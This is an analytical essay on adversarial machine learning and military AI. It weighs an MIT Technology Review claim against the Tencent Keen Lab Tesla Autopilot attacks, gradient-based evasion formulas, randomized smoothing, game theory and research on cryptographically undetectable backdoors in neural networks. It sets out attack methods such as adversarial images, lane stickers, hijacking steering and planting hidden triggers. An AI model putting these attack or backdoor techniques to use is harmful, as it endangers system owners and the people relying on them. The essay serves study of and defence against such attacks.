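# Whether an adversary who understands an AI system's algorithm can render it useless or turn it against its owners

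## The claim, its source and the terms needed to test it

Adversarial machine learning is the part of computer security that studies attacks on programs that learn from data, and defences against those attacks. In October 2019 the journalist Will Knight applied its findings to war in *Military artificial intelligence can be easily and dangerously fooled*, published in MIT Technology Review. He wrote that an enemy familiar with the workings of an AI algorithm could "render it useless or even turn it against its owners". He also suggested that the side that masters the software's weaknesses might win an AI arms race, even if the other side has more impressive weapons. The suggestion mattered because China and the United States were both building military plans around AI at the time.

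Knight's main evidence was a set of tests that a Chinese security laboratory had run on a Tesla earlier that year. He also described a turtle that four MIT researchers had 3D-printed, which a vision program labelled a rifle even as they rotated it and turned it upside down. He then suggested possible military uses: camouflage designed to hide tanks from drones, missiles blinded or steered back towards friendly targets, and intelligence software fed false information. These uses were conjecture, and the attacks that the article documents were on civilian systems.

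The claim also doesn't specify how much the adversary knows or can do. Someone who "knows how an AI algorithm works" might have read a textbook or might hold a complete copy of the program. Even an adversary with a copy still has to get a doctored picture or object in front of the right camera. Making a system useless also differs from turning it against its owners, because owners can switch off a system if they notice it has stopped working, but they may not notice that it is serving an enemy.

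### The tests on the Tesla

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) is an account by Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, of its own work on a Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The researchers started with root privilege, meaning full administrative control, on the Autopilot computer, which they gained through a conventional software flaw. They could also reverse-engineer its programs because Tesla had not encrypted the firmware.

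The wipers were an easy first target. Automatic wipers traditionally use an optical sensor and start when raindrops reduce the light reaching it below a set level. Tesla instead fed pictures from a fisheye camera to a neural network, which estimated the probability that the windscreen was wet as a number between 0 and 1. The team inserted its own code at the network's input and output, so it could submit any picture and read the score.

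The researchers then generated 50 patterns of random noise, added them to a picture, and had the car score the results. They shifted each pattern towards a mix of its own best version so far and the best version of any pattern so far, then scored them all again. After several rounds, the picture's score had risen from 0.0113 to 0.8204. The altered picture started the wipers when the researchers uploaded it, although they could hardly tell it from the original by eye.

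Anyone who can upload a doctored picture already controls the computer, so this was not much of an attack yet. The team next put a screen in front of the car and ran the search through the car's camera. Scattered black and white specks barely changed the score. A texture that graphics programmers use to imitate stone and water changed it much more, with the same effect as sprinkling water on the glass.

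In its lane-marking tests, the team first tried to make a line disappear from the car's map of the road. It managed this only with patches that it judged too conspicuous for a driver to miss, and it concluded that Tesla's lane recognition was robust, perhaps because Tesla had trained it on many broken and half-covered lines. The team then reasoned that software so good at detecting poor lines might also detect a line that was not there. When it painted three small squares into a camera image, the software detected a lane with high confidence. The team next put small stickers on the ground at an intersection, and the car, steering itself, followed them as a continuation of its right-hand line and crossed into the oncoming lane. Knight described this as a slight modification of the lane markings, but by the lab's account the team had added stickers, and altering an existing line had worked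 only with conspicuous patches.

Knight left out that the team also injected code into the Autopilot service that sends commands to the steering, then steered the car with a wireless gamepad. This worked without restriction when the car was parked and when it was in cruise control at high speed. It is a literal case of turning a machine against its owner, but the researchers did it through a conventional break-in, without fooling a neural network.

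It is less clear how much the team knew about the networks themselves. It had a file that laid out the layers of the rain network. But Tesla had converted the network's arithmetic to a compact form and compiled some of the layers privately, so the researchers treated the whole network as a black box and tested it from outside. Each test took at least a second, too slow for several standard methods of attack. Still, they had a working system and were free to experiment on it. The most dangerous result, the stickers, seems to have required the least knowledge of the networks, since the lab describes trying out a hunch without any calculation.

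The lab also stressed that the wiper and lane attacks work on cars that have not been rooted. It needed deep access to one car to prepare the attacks, but delivering them takes only a screen or some stickers. An army that has captured an enemy drone intact would be in much the same position.

Tesla played down the two camera attacks in replies that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with its summary. It called the wiper test "not a real-world situation that drivers would face" and pointed out that a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the wheel or the brakes. It added that it had fixed the main flaw behind the gamepad attack in updates in 2017 and 2018. According to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, Tesla also told the lab that the work had taken "an extraordinary amount of time, effort, and skill". The point about the driver is fair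 for a car with somebody at the wheel but would count for less with an uncrewed vehicle, and a hostile state can supply the time and skill.

So the tests support the second half of Knight's claim better than the first. Nobody made Autopilot useless, and the attempt to hide a lane line from it failed whenever the changes were subtle enough for a driver to overlook. The stickers came close to turning the car against its occupants, but only for one manoeuvre at one prepared spot. Knight's claim requires the enemy to know how the algorithm works, but the team got its results with much less than full knowledge.

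### How a model comes by its behaviour

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A picture enters as a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. The first layer multiplies those numbers by other numbers, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer, and so on until the last layer produces an output such as the label "tank". The multipliers are called weights. The architecture is the number of layers, their types and how they connect. A model is an architecture with its trained weights. Its output for input $x$ given weights $w$ is written $f_w(x)$.

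Training sets the weights. The developers start from arbitrary values, feed in a picture whose correct label $y$ they know, and measure how wrong the output is with a formula called the loss, $L(f_w(x), y)$. Calculus tells them in which direction to nudge each weight so that the loss falls a little. They repeat this over a great many pictures until the outputs are mostly right. (The same calculus, applied to the picture with the weights held still, tells an attacker which pixels to change.)

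No one writes down what a tank looks like. In the Tesla, an engineer could find, read and correct the rule that started the wipers when the rain score passed a threshold. But the score itself came from the model's weights, which contain no such line to correct. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a policy study from Harvard, traces the weakness to how models learn. A model picks up patterns from a finite set of examples and works on inputs that resemble them, while an attacker can invent unlimited variations that the examples never covered. On that view, the weakness is not a programming mistake, and an attacker can exploit it without hacking the target. The Tesla tests qualify the last point. The attacks on the cameras could be delivered without hacking, but the lab developed them on a car it had hacked.

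### Degrees of knowledge

"Knowing the algorithm" can mean at least six things. Many of these meanings go back to *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), which ranked attackers by the information they have. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) later listed the parts of a system that its owner might reveal or keep secret.

| What the adversary has | What it allows | Did the Tencent team have it? |
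|---|---|---|
| The general method: how people build and train such models | Practising on home-made models | Yes |
| The architecture | Building a closer stand-in | Yes, for the rain network |
| The training data, or similar data | Training a stand-in that makes similar decisions | No sign of it |
| The ability to run queries | Trying an input, reading the output, adjusting, trying again | Yes, with exact scores |
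| The weights, together with the architecture | Computing an attack on the exact model | Not in a form it could compute with |
| Observed behaviour alone | Collecting inputs and outputs without choosing the inputs | Yes, and much more |

These do not form a strict order, since a thief may have the weights but none of the training data, and a paying customer may run a million queries without learning the architecture. A query also reveals less when the system returns only a label than when it returns a score.

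Researchers usually describe this with a few terms. White-box access means that the attacker has the architecture and weights and can run computations with them. Black-box access means that the attacker cannot see inside the model and works from its outputs or from a substitute model. Gray-box access is anything in between, including the Tencent team's level of access. Definitions of white-box access differ. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues for the US standards institute NIST, includes knowledge of the training data, whereas *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, requires only the model and its parameters. The narrower definition suits a military case better, because a captured device normally contains the weights but not the training images. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible,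 and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a "no-box" category for an attacker who cannot even query the model.

Such an attacker depends on transfer, meaning that an attack built on one model also works on a different model. The value of secrecy depends largely on how often attacks transfer. An adversary can also gain more access by obtaining the full model. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) describes two ways this can happen. An insider can leak the model, or an opponent can get hold of a device and reverse-engineer its software.

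### Kinds of attack and what they achieve

An evasion attack leaves the model unchanged and feeds it an adversarial example, an input crafted to make it fail. In the definition that Carlini and colleagues use, an adversarial example is an altered version $x'$ of a natural input $x$ that stays within a small distance of the original, $D(x, x') \leq \epsilon$, and that the model gets wrong. They concede that the small distance matters less in practice than in the laboratory, because a virus that evades a detector is a successful attack however much its code has changed, provided that it still works as a virus. An adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern placed in a scene, is likewise not designed to keep every pixel nearly the same.

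Poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from. An attacker can use it to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a chosen trigger appears, such as a particular mark on a vehicle. Model extraction means building a working copy of a model from its answers to many queries.

Each of these requires something besides knowledge, so Vassilev and colleagues list an attacker's capabilities separately from what the attacker knows. Evasion requires control over the model's inputs, while poisoning requires access to its training data, often months or years before the model is used. A backdoor planted through data requires both, because someone has to insert the trigger during training and then present it to the finished model. An adversary who knows every weight of an enemy's model but can reach neither its sensors nor its training data can do very little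 with that knowledge.

Attacks differ in their results as much as in their methods. The simplest result is a random error, where any wrong answer will do ($f(x') \neq y$). This is enough to hide a tank, since it does not matter whether the software labels it a barn or a bush. A chosen error is harder because the attacker needs a particular wrong answer $t$, so that $f(x') = t$, such as an ambulance being labeled a tank. It is also the first outcome that lets the adversary use the system for their own ends. The distinction depends on the task, however. Malware detection has only two possible answers, so every miss is also the error the attacker wanted.

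Errors can also make a system useless by leading its owner to lose trust in it and stop using it. The Belfer Center describes an attacker who makes a security camera raise the alarm at stray cats and swaying trees until the operators turn it off, after which a real intruder walks in. Vassilev and colleagues also describe inputs that tie up a model's computing resources and delay its answers. An attacker needs only black-box access to do this.

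The hidden behaviour a backdoor produces is worse for the owner than frequent error because the model performs well in every test that lacks the trigger. Takeover of the whole system goes further still. It needs separate treatment because it may not depend on the model at all, as the gamepad attack on the Tesla shows. Other routes to takeover are specific to AI. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, trace system compromise to malicious code packed into a model that the victim installs, and to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text that a language model processes.

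Finally, an adversary may reuse a stolen copy. Kiribuchi and colleagues mention sale on the black market, and they call extraction a stepping stone to other attacks, such as evasion. Such theft leaves the original fully working, but it gives the adversary the owner's capability and a copy on which to practise attacks.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

Cryptographers have long faced a version of Knight's problem. In 1883 August Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published an article on military ciphers that set out six requirements for a good one. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives them in English. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it causes no trouble if the enemy steals it. The third is that the correspondents must be able to change the key easily. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs' principle is that a cipher should stay secure when an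 opponent knows everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon, who later developed a mathematical theory of ciphers, phrased the assumption as "the enemy knows the system".

If trained models met this standard, Knight's claim would be false, because an enemy who knew the algorithm but not the key would gain nothing from that knowledge. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They argue that a defender should assume attackers know how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker who can query the system cannot work it out.

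The weights are the obvious candidate for a key, but they do badly on both tests. Replacing them takes another training run, whereas a new cipher key takes a moment to generate. They can also leak through queries. Kiribuchi and colleagues cite research that recovered parameters, decision boundaries or working copies this way. An old cipher key is useless against new messages once it has been replaced, but an old attack on a model may still work after the weights are changed because, according to *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, different models often share a large part of their errors.

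Randomness is a better candidate. If the system draws fresh random numbers each time it processes an input, Carlini and colleagues accept those numbers as a legitimate secret, even when the attacker knows how the system draws them, though this doesn't make them an effective defence. A single fixed random quantity added to every output would not stay secret, because an attacker could find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

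Several groups have tried to build a proper key into a model. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, add a secret block to the system and allow the attacker to know the architecture, the data and the output for every input. They do not address an attacker who also has the key. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a key to scramble each picture just before it enters the model, but the key is not easy to replace because the model must then be retrained.

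These schemes also lack the kind of proof that makes Kerckhoffs's principle safe to rely on in cryptography, where some ciphers are proven secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proof exists for the learning algorithms in wide use. Most defences remain in use only because they appear to have worked so far.

For armed forces, where the key is kept would matter as much as the mathematics. A drone that has to work out of contact with its base must carry its key on board, and an enemy who captures it intact may recover both the model and the key. *Sitatapatra* (2019) addresses part of this problem by embedding different keys in different copies of a network, so that an attack developed on one copy should fail on a copy with another key. According to the paper, giving each unit its own key would be impractical for mass-market goods that sell for a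 few dollars. The same limit may apply to large numbers of cheap drones, and if drones share a key, an enemy who recovers it from one would have the key to all of them.

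## What theory says about attacking a model whose workings are known

Armed forces cannot count on keeping a model's weights secret, so it matters how much an enemy gains by having them. The gain is easiest to calculate for a program much simpler than a neural network. Suppose the program checks a picture for a tank by multiplying each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adding up the products. The score is $w \cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i$, and the program reports a tank whenever the score is above zero.

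An attacker who wants to hide a tank has to lower this score. To stay unnoticed, they change no number by more than a small amount $\epsilon$. If they know the weights, they can lower every number that has a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and raise every number that has a negative one by $\epsilon$. Each change lowers the score, and the total drop is $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$.

Suppose the picture has 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1, each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. One change moves the score by only 0.0001, too little to matter, but all 10,000 together move it by 1.0. A tank that scored 0.4 now scores −0.6, and the program misses it.

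Without the weights, the attacker can only guess whether to raise or lower each number. Most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is $\epsilon \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, or 0.01. The tank still scores about 0.4. Knowing the weights therefore makes the same amount of tampering a hundred times as effective. When the weights are all about the same size, this factor is the square root of the number of inputs, so it is 1,000 for a picture made of a million numbers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) to explain how changes too small for people to see can add up to a large change in a model's output.

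The attacker needs only the signs of the weights, and can get some of them wrong. If 75% of the signs are right, three quarters of the changes help and one quarter hurt, leaving a shift of 0.5, which still brings the tank down to −0.1. Even 55% gives a shift of 0.1, ten times the effect of guessing. An attacker might reach that accuracy by training their own model on similar pictures, if its weights mostly agree in sign with the target's. This is why an attack can transfer to a model that the attacker has never seen. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that near-linear behaviour explains transfer between real networks.

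If this simple program returns exact scores, an attacker who doesn't know the weights can work out all of them in 10,001 queries by varying one input at a time and measuring how much the score changes.

### From a weighted sum to a neural network

A neural network has many layers, so no single weight shows which way to push a pixel. The calculus that developers use in training does show it. For each pixel, it gives the rate at which the loss rises as the pixel gets brighter. The list of these rates is called the gradient, written $\nabla_x L$, and it takes over the role of $w$:

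$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_w(x), y)\big)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method. Computing the gradient exactly requires the weights of every layer, which is why white-box access is so useful to an attacker. To make the model output a particular wrong label $t$, the attacker replaces the correct label $y$ with $t$ and subtracts the second term instead of adding it.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the method works because designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. They changed the label that GoogLeNet, a well-known image model, gave a photograph by altering each pixel value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

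Later measurements have cast doubt on the explanation that these attacks work because networks are nearly linear, though not on the attack method itself. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how networks' outputs change along the straight line from a picture to its attacked version. If the networks were nearly linear there, the outputs should have bent at few points, but they bent at significantly more points than along lines in random directions.

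An attacker can cope with the bends by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x_k + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_w(x_k), y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the step, $S$ is the set of changes that the attacker may make, and $\Pi$ pulls the picture back whenever it strays outside that set. They ran this search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test pictures, and for any one picture it kept ending at much the same loss. They concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to find anything much more damaging, though they could not rule out rare exceptions.

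### Training against the worst case

A developer can run the same attacks during training. Mądry and colleagues express the aim of adversarial training in one formula:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(f_w(x + \delta), y) \Big]$$

For a picture $x$ with the correct label $y$, the attacker picks the change $\delta$ in $S$ that raises the loss the most. The developer then looks for the weights $w$ that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the data $D$. In practice, the developer attacks each batch of pictures using the current weights, then trains on the altered pictures.

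The attacker in this formula knows all the weights and chooses $\delta$ after the developer has fixed them. So if training brought the worst-case loss close to zero, an enemy with a stolen copy of the model could achieve almost nothing with the changes $S$ allows.

A low loss doesn't guarantee robustness, because gradient attacks only approximate the worst change and may have missed a more damaging one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. The loss also stays well above zero on harder tasks. Under the strongest attacks they tried, Mądry and colleagues' best networks classified more than 89% of handwritten digits correctly, but only 46% of the images in CIFAR10, a standard test set of small colour photographs. The networks also had to be much larger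 than ordinary accuracy requires, because the boundary between two classes needs a more complicated shape to stay far enough from every picture.

Adversarial training does not always make a model worse on ordinary pictures. In an early version, Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean digits and the loss on attacked ones, and the error rate on clean digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. They also found that training on random noise of the same size as the attacks gave almost no protection, for the same reason that random changes barely moved the score in the tank example.

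### A guarantee from added noise

Randomized smoothing replaces the hope that no better attack exists with a proof. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common label. In the notation of Cohen and colleagues, with $c$ standing for a possible label, the smoothed model is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \, P\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

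where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Suppose the leading label wins a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up wins $p_B$. Then no change to the picture shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the answer. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, and $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a vote of 90% to 10%, $R$ is about 0.64. The idea behind the proof is that a small change to the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The new cloud overlaps the old one so much that the vote cannot swing far.

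The proof makes no assumption about the underlying model, so an enemy who has read every weight is still bound by $R$. One weakness is that nobody can compute a neural network's vote shares exactly, so the system has to estimate them by sampling and accept a small chance of error. The other is the loss of accuracy, which Cohen and colleagues measured on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

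| Noise level $\sigma$ | Right on unaltered pictures | Length of change | Right, and provably stable up to this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise buys a longer radius, but it also hides the details that the model needs to recognise anything.

These lengths are small. A change of length 1.0 can turn one pixel from black to white, or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each out of 255. If a coat of paint covered a twentieth of a 224-by-224-pixel picture, or about 2,500 pixels, and altered each of them by 100 steps, the change would have a length of nearly 20, more than six times the largest radius in the table.

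Paint therefore falls outside the guarantee. A larger $S$ in adversarial training could cover it in principle, but Mądry and colleagues limited how much each pixel could change and left broader definitions of similarity to later work. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on vision models, treats patches and painted textures as a separate class from pixel changes. Such attacks are harder to design because they have to work under different lighting and from different angles, but they don't have to be small.

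Decoys are even further from what these theorems cover. An inflatable tank changes a picture of an empty field by more than the slight alterations the theorems address. A model that labels it "tank" is correctly applying what it learned, so smoothing would only make that label more stable.

### When being known does no harm

Game theory describes which strategies remain just as good after an opponent has learned them. For example, a defender might have one guard for two sites, a depot worth 3 and a bridge worth 1. The attacker strikes one site and wins its value if the guard is at the other.

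If the guard always stands at the depot, an informed attacker strikes the bridge and the defender loses 1. Suppose instead that the guard goes to the depot with probability $p$ and to the bridge otherwise. The defender then loses an average of $3(1-p)$ if the attacker strikes the depot and $p$ if the attacker strikes the bridge. These are equal at $p = 0.75$, where the average loss is 0.75 whichever target the attacker chooses, even if the attacker knows $p$.

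This works only if the odds are right. A defender who tossed a coin each day would lose 1.5 on average to an attacker who knew about the coin, because the attacker would always strike the depot. The guard's actual position also has to stay secret from an attacker who knows the odds, just as a cipher's key has to stay secret from one who knows the system. An attacker who could see the guard's position would take the bridge three days in four and the depot on the other, again winning 1.5 on average. The defender would do better to keep the guard at the depot permanently. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) proves more generally, for the monitoring of computer networks, that random choices can help the defender only while the attacker has to respond to the odds and cannot see the current draw.

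Researchers measure a strategy's weakness by its exploitability. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) defines this as how much the best possible reply gains above the value of the game, which is the result when both sides play perfectly. The value here is 0.75, so the exploitability is 0.25 for the fixed guard, 0.75 for the coin and zero for the correct odds. Knowing a strategy helps an opponent only if its exploitability is above zero. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a strategy with zero exploitability exists in every two-player game with finitely many options and directly opposed interests.

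It is plausible that an attacker knows the odds. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) gives the usual reason, which is that a defender has to act every day and a patient attacker can watch. It also notes doubts about how much attackers actually observe. In the depot game, how much the attacker observes doesn't matter, because 0.75 is the best choice whether or not the attacker knows it. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) finds that the same is true of a broad class of games in which the attacker can strike only one target, but often not of games in which the attacker can strike several at once.

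A deployed model's weights are fixed, so it gives the same answer to the same picture every time, and an attacker with a copy can test attacks until one works. An army could carry several models and choose one at random for each picture, but this would help only if the models failed on different inputs. In the tank example, an attack that gets 75% of the signs right for a second model is still half as strong against that model as against the first.

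Nobody knows how to calculate a perfect strategy for tasks of realistic size. Wang and colleagues note that nobody can compute exploitability exactly even for Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible positions. They trained opponents against a fixed copy of a superhuman Go program, and these opponents beat it in more than 97% of games.

### Backdoors that no inspection can find

With a backdoor, the adversary is the one with a secret, even though the model's owner can read every weight. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a client who pays an outside firm to train a model. The firm delivers a well-performing model and keeps a backdoor key, which lets it change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no test that finishes in a practical amount of time can distinguish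 the model from one trained honestly.

Their first method uses digital signatures. A sender signs a message with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody can forge it without the secret one. The firm builds into the model a signature checker that treats one part of each input as a message and another as a possible signature. Ordinary inputs contain no valid signature, so the model answers normally. When the adversary writes a valid one into the input, the checker changes the answer.

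This backdoor works for any model, provided that one-way functions (calculations that are easy to do but impractical to reverse) exist. A client who can only run queries will not find an input on which the backdoored model and the honest one differ. Intercepting a few triggers does not help the client make new ones, because a signature for one message does not work for another. But Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) that a client who inspects the weights can easily discover the signature checker.

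Goldwasser and colleagues' stronger result applies even when the client has the weights and the training data. It concerns a simple network with one hidden layer, whose weights the firm draws at random and never trains. The firm runs the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, which look ordinary but contain a faint pattern along one secret direction. Each unit in the hidden layer computes a cosine, and adding the secret direction to an input flips the sign of every cosine, which reverses the model's answer. To detect the pattern, the client would have to solve a problem at least as hard as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which are regular grids of points. Some encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same lattice problem being impractical to solve.

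A backdoor of this kind gives a model a secret key, as Kerckhoffs's principle calls for, but the adversary holds it. Such backdoors also make robustness hard to certify. Even if a training method produced models with no adversarial examples, a backdoored version of it would yield a model that looks identical to a robust one but can be fooled on every input.

Smoothing offers partial protection, since its proof does not depend on who trained the model. A trigger that is small compared with the noise cannot change the vote, but an adversary who knows the noise level can prepare a larger one. The adversary can also corrupt the model's answers for every picture close to a chosen one (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*), and the vote will then be stable but wrong.

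The lattice backdoor's trigger is the same for every input, so anyone who works it out from one altered picture can use it on all others. The backdoor may also give the firm that planted it less of an advantage over outsiders than it seems to. According to the 2022 paper, the backdoor needs much smaller changes than natural adversarial examples do. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) reply in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger attacks on the same model.

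Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor for deep networks that avoids that weakness. It lets the adversary change an input substantially while the output, which should also change, stays almost the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find such pairs of inputs. If the first layer compresses its input heavily, even an inspector with unlimited computing power has almost no chance of telling the model from one without a backdoor. The proof requires that layer to consist of fixed random numbers, the later layers to neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs to be whole numbers within a limited range. Some real models are built roughly this way, but many are not.

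Two other groups designed backdoors for models closer to the image models in common use. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, add a faint pattern to the last layers of an already trained model and cover it with random noise. Under a standard assumption about the difficulty of finding sparse patterns in noisy data, no efficient test can distinguish the result from a clean model with the same kind of noise added. Eggen and colleagues object that such noise-covered weights do not occur naturally, so the proof compares the backdoored model with something no honest developer would deliver. An army that could recognise models with noise in their weights could refuse them. Eggen and colleagues' own backdoor strengthens directions that the network has already learned, but they conjecture, and do not prove, that inspectors cannot detect it.

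An adversary who can reach only the training data is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The backdoor works only if the training procedure learns the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the model cannot learn it either, and the backdoor does not work. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and an enemy who saves a backdoor for the first day of a war will not have supplied any.

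### Defence without detection

An owner may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this in the 2024 paper with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, the user picks a random number $u$, asks the program for $x + u$ and $y - u$, and asks it to add the two answers. Each question on its own looks random, so the user is unlikely to hit an input that an adversary has prepared. Repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

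The paper extends the method to learned models when the correct answers follow a simple pattern, for example when they are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. The method works without access to the weights or trust in whoever trained the model. However, the task must have that structure, and nobody has shown that recognising vehicles in photographs does.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines for which kinds of model a defender can recognise a trigger. In its game, an attacker alters a model so that it changes its answer on a randomly chosen trigger and almost nowhere else. The defender, who can read the altered model, must say whether a given input is the trigger. With unlimited computing power, the defender wins if the alteration affects few enough inputs, given the model's complexity. With realistic computing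 power, the defender still wins for any class of models that an algorithm can learn efficiently, but loses for general-purpose circuits under certain cryptographic assumptions. A real attacker would choose the trigger, which the game forbids because it would make the attack too easy.

### Whether theory settles the question

Goldwasser and colleagues cite proofs that in $d$ dimensions a random point almost always lies within a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ of the boundary of any non-trivial classifier, so some adversarial examples are unavoidable. But photographs are not random points, and a distance of $\sqrt{d}$ spread evenly over $d$ pixels is a change to each pixel that does not shrink as pictures get larger. In favour of defence, Goodfellow and colleagues point to a theorem that a network with a large enough hidden layer can approximate any function, including one that resists small changes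 to its input, though the theorem does not provide a way to train such a network.

Theory therefore proves neither that defence is impossible nor that it is attainable for the systems armies want to use. Most of the impossibility proofs concern finding backdoors planted by someone who controlled the training, and an enemy who only captures a drone has no such control. The guarantees that hold against such an enemy cover only changes much smaller than a coat of paint. Knight wrote that an enemy who knows the algorithm "could" defeat it. The mathematics supports that possibility but does not establish how likely it is.

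## Laboratory tests of how much an attacker gains from knowing the model

Researchers can measure how much an attacker gains from knowing a model by attacking it several times, each time with different information about it, and counting its mistakes. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of this kind that RAND, a non-profit US research organisation, ran as part of a study of the risks to military AI.

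They trained a small neural network on CIFAR-10, which Mądry and colleagues also used. CIFAR-10 contains about 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square and showing one of ten kinds of object, such as a truck, a ship or a dog. The network labelled 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. Other networks do far better, but the experiment required training many networks, so the team chose a simple design that trains quickly.

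The attacker used the fast gradient sign method and could change every pixel. When the attacker knew the weights, it computed the changes on the target itself. In the other four cases, it trained a substitute network, computed the changes on the substitute, and then tried the altered pictures on the target. When the attacker lacked a piece of information, the researchers assumed it guessed wrong. For example, an attacker who did not know the architecture built a substitute half the size of the target.

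| What the attacker had | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| The weights and everything else | 65 | 8% |
| The training data and the architecture | 63 | 10% |
| The architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| The training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Neither | 55 | 18% |

Guessing at random among ten labels would be right 10% of the time. The network's accuracy fell slightly below that level when the attacker had the weights, and to slightly above it when the attacker knew nothing about the model. Knowing the model helped, but keeping it secret protected the owner very little, since the least informed attacker still did 85% as much damage as the best informed one. Zhang and colleagues consider either result enough to disrupt an operation.

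Knowing only the architecture gained the attacker 3 points and knowing only the training data gained 2, but knowing both gained 8. This makes sense if a substitute with the same design, trained on the same pictures, ends up close to the original. Differences of a point or two could easily be chance, though. The researchers advise the Department of Defense to prioritize protecting its weights and training data, but in their results the architecture helped the attacker slightly more than the data did, and in a note they call the advantage from such details minor.

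Even the "neither" attacker in the bottom row knew the ten categories and had pictures very like the ones the target had learned from. Zhang and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that any substitute trained on such pictures will resemble the target. To check, they heavily blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera, and the target's accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%. But an army that has to guess at the secret infrared images used to train a foreign program could be much further off than the blurred pictures were.

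Other features of the experiment probably make the weights look less useful to an attacker than they are. The fast gradient sign method takes only one step, so it makes poor use of the weights. The target also had no defence, so even attacks built on substitute models reduced its accuracy close to chance, and using the weights could reduce it little further. Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary from case to case, and they recommend that the department repeat the measurement on models it uses. Their report, which also covers physical tests with a drone and work on radar and speech, concludes that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the department than academic research implies.

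### Models in reserve and scrambled pictures

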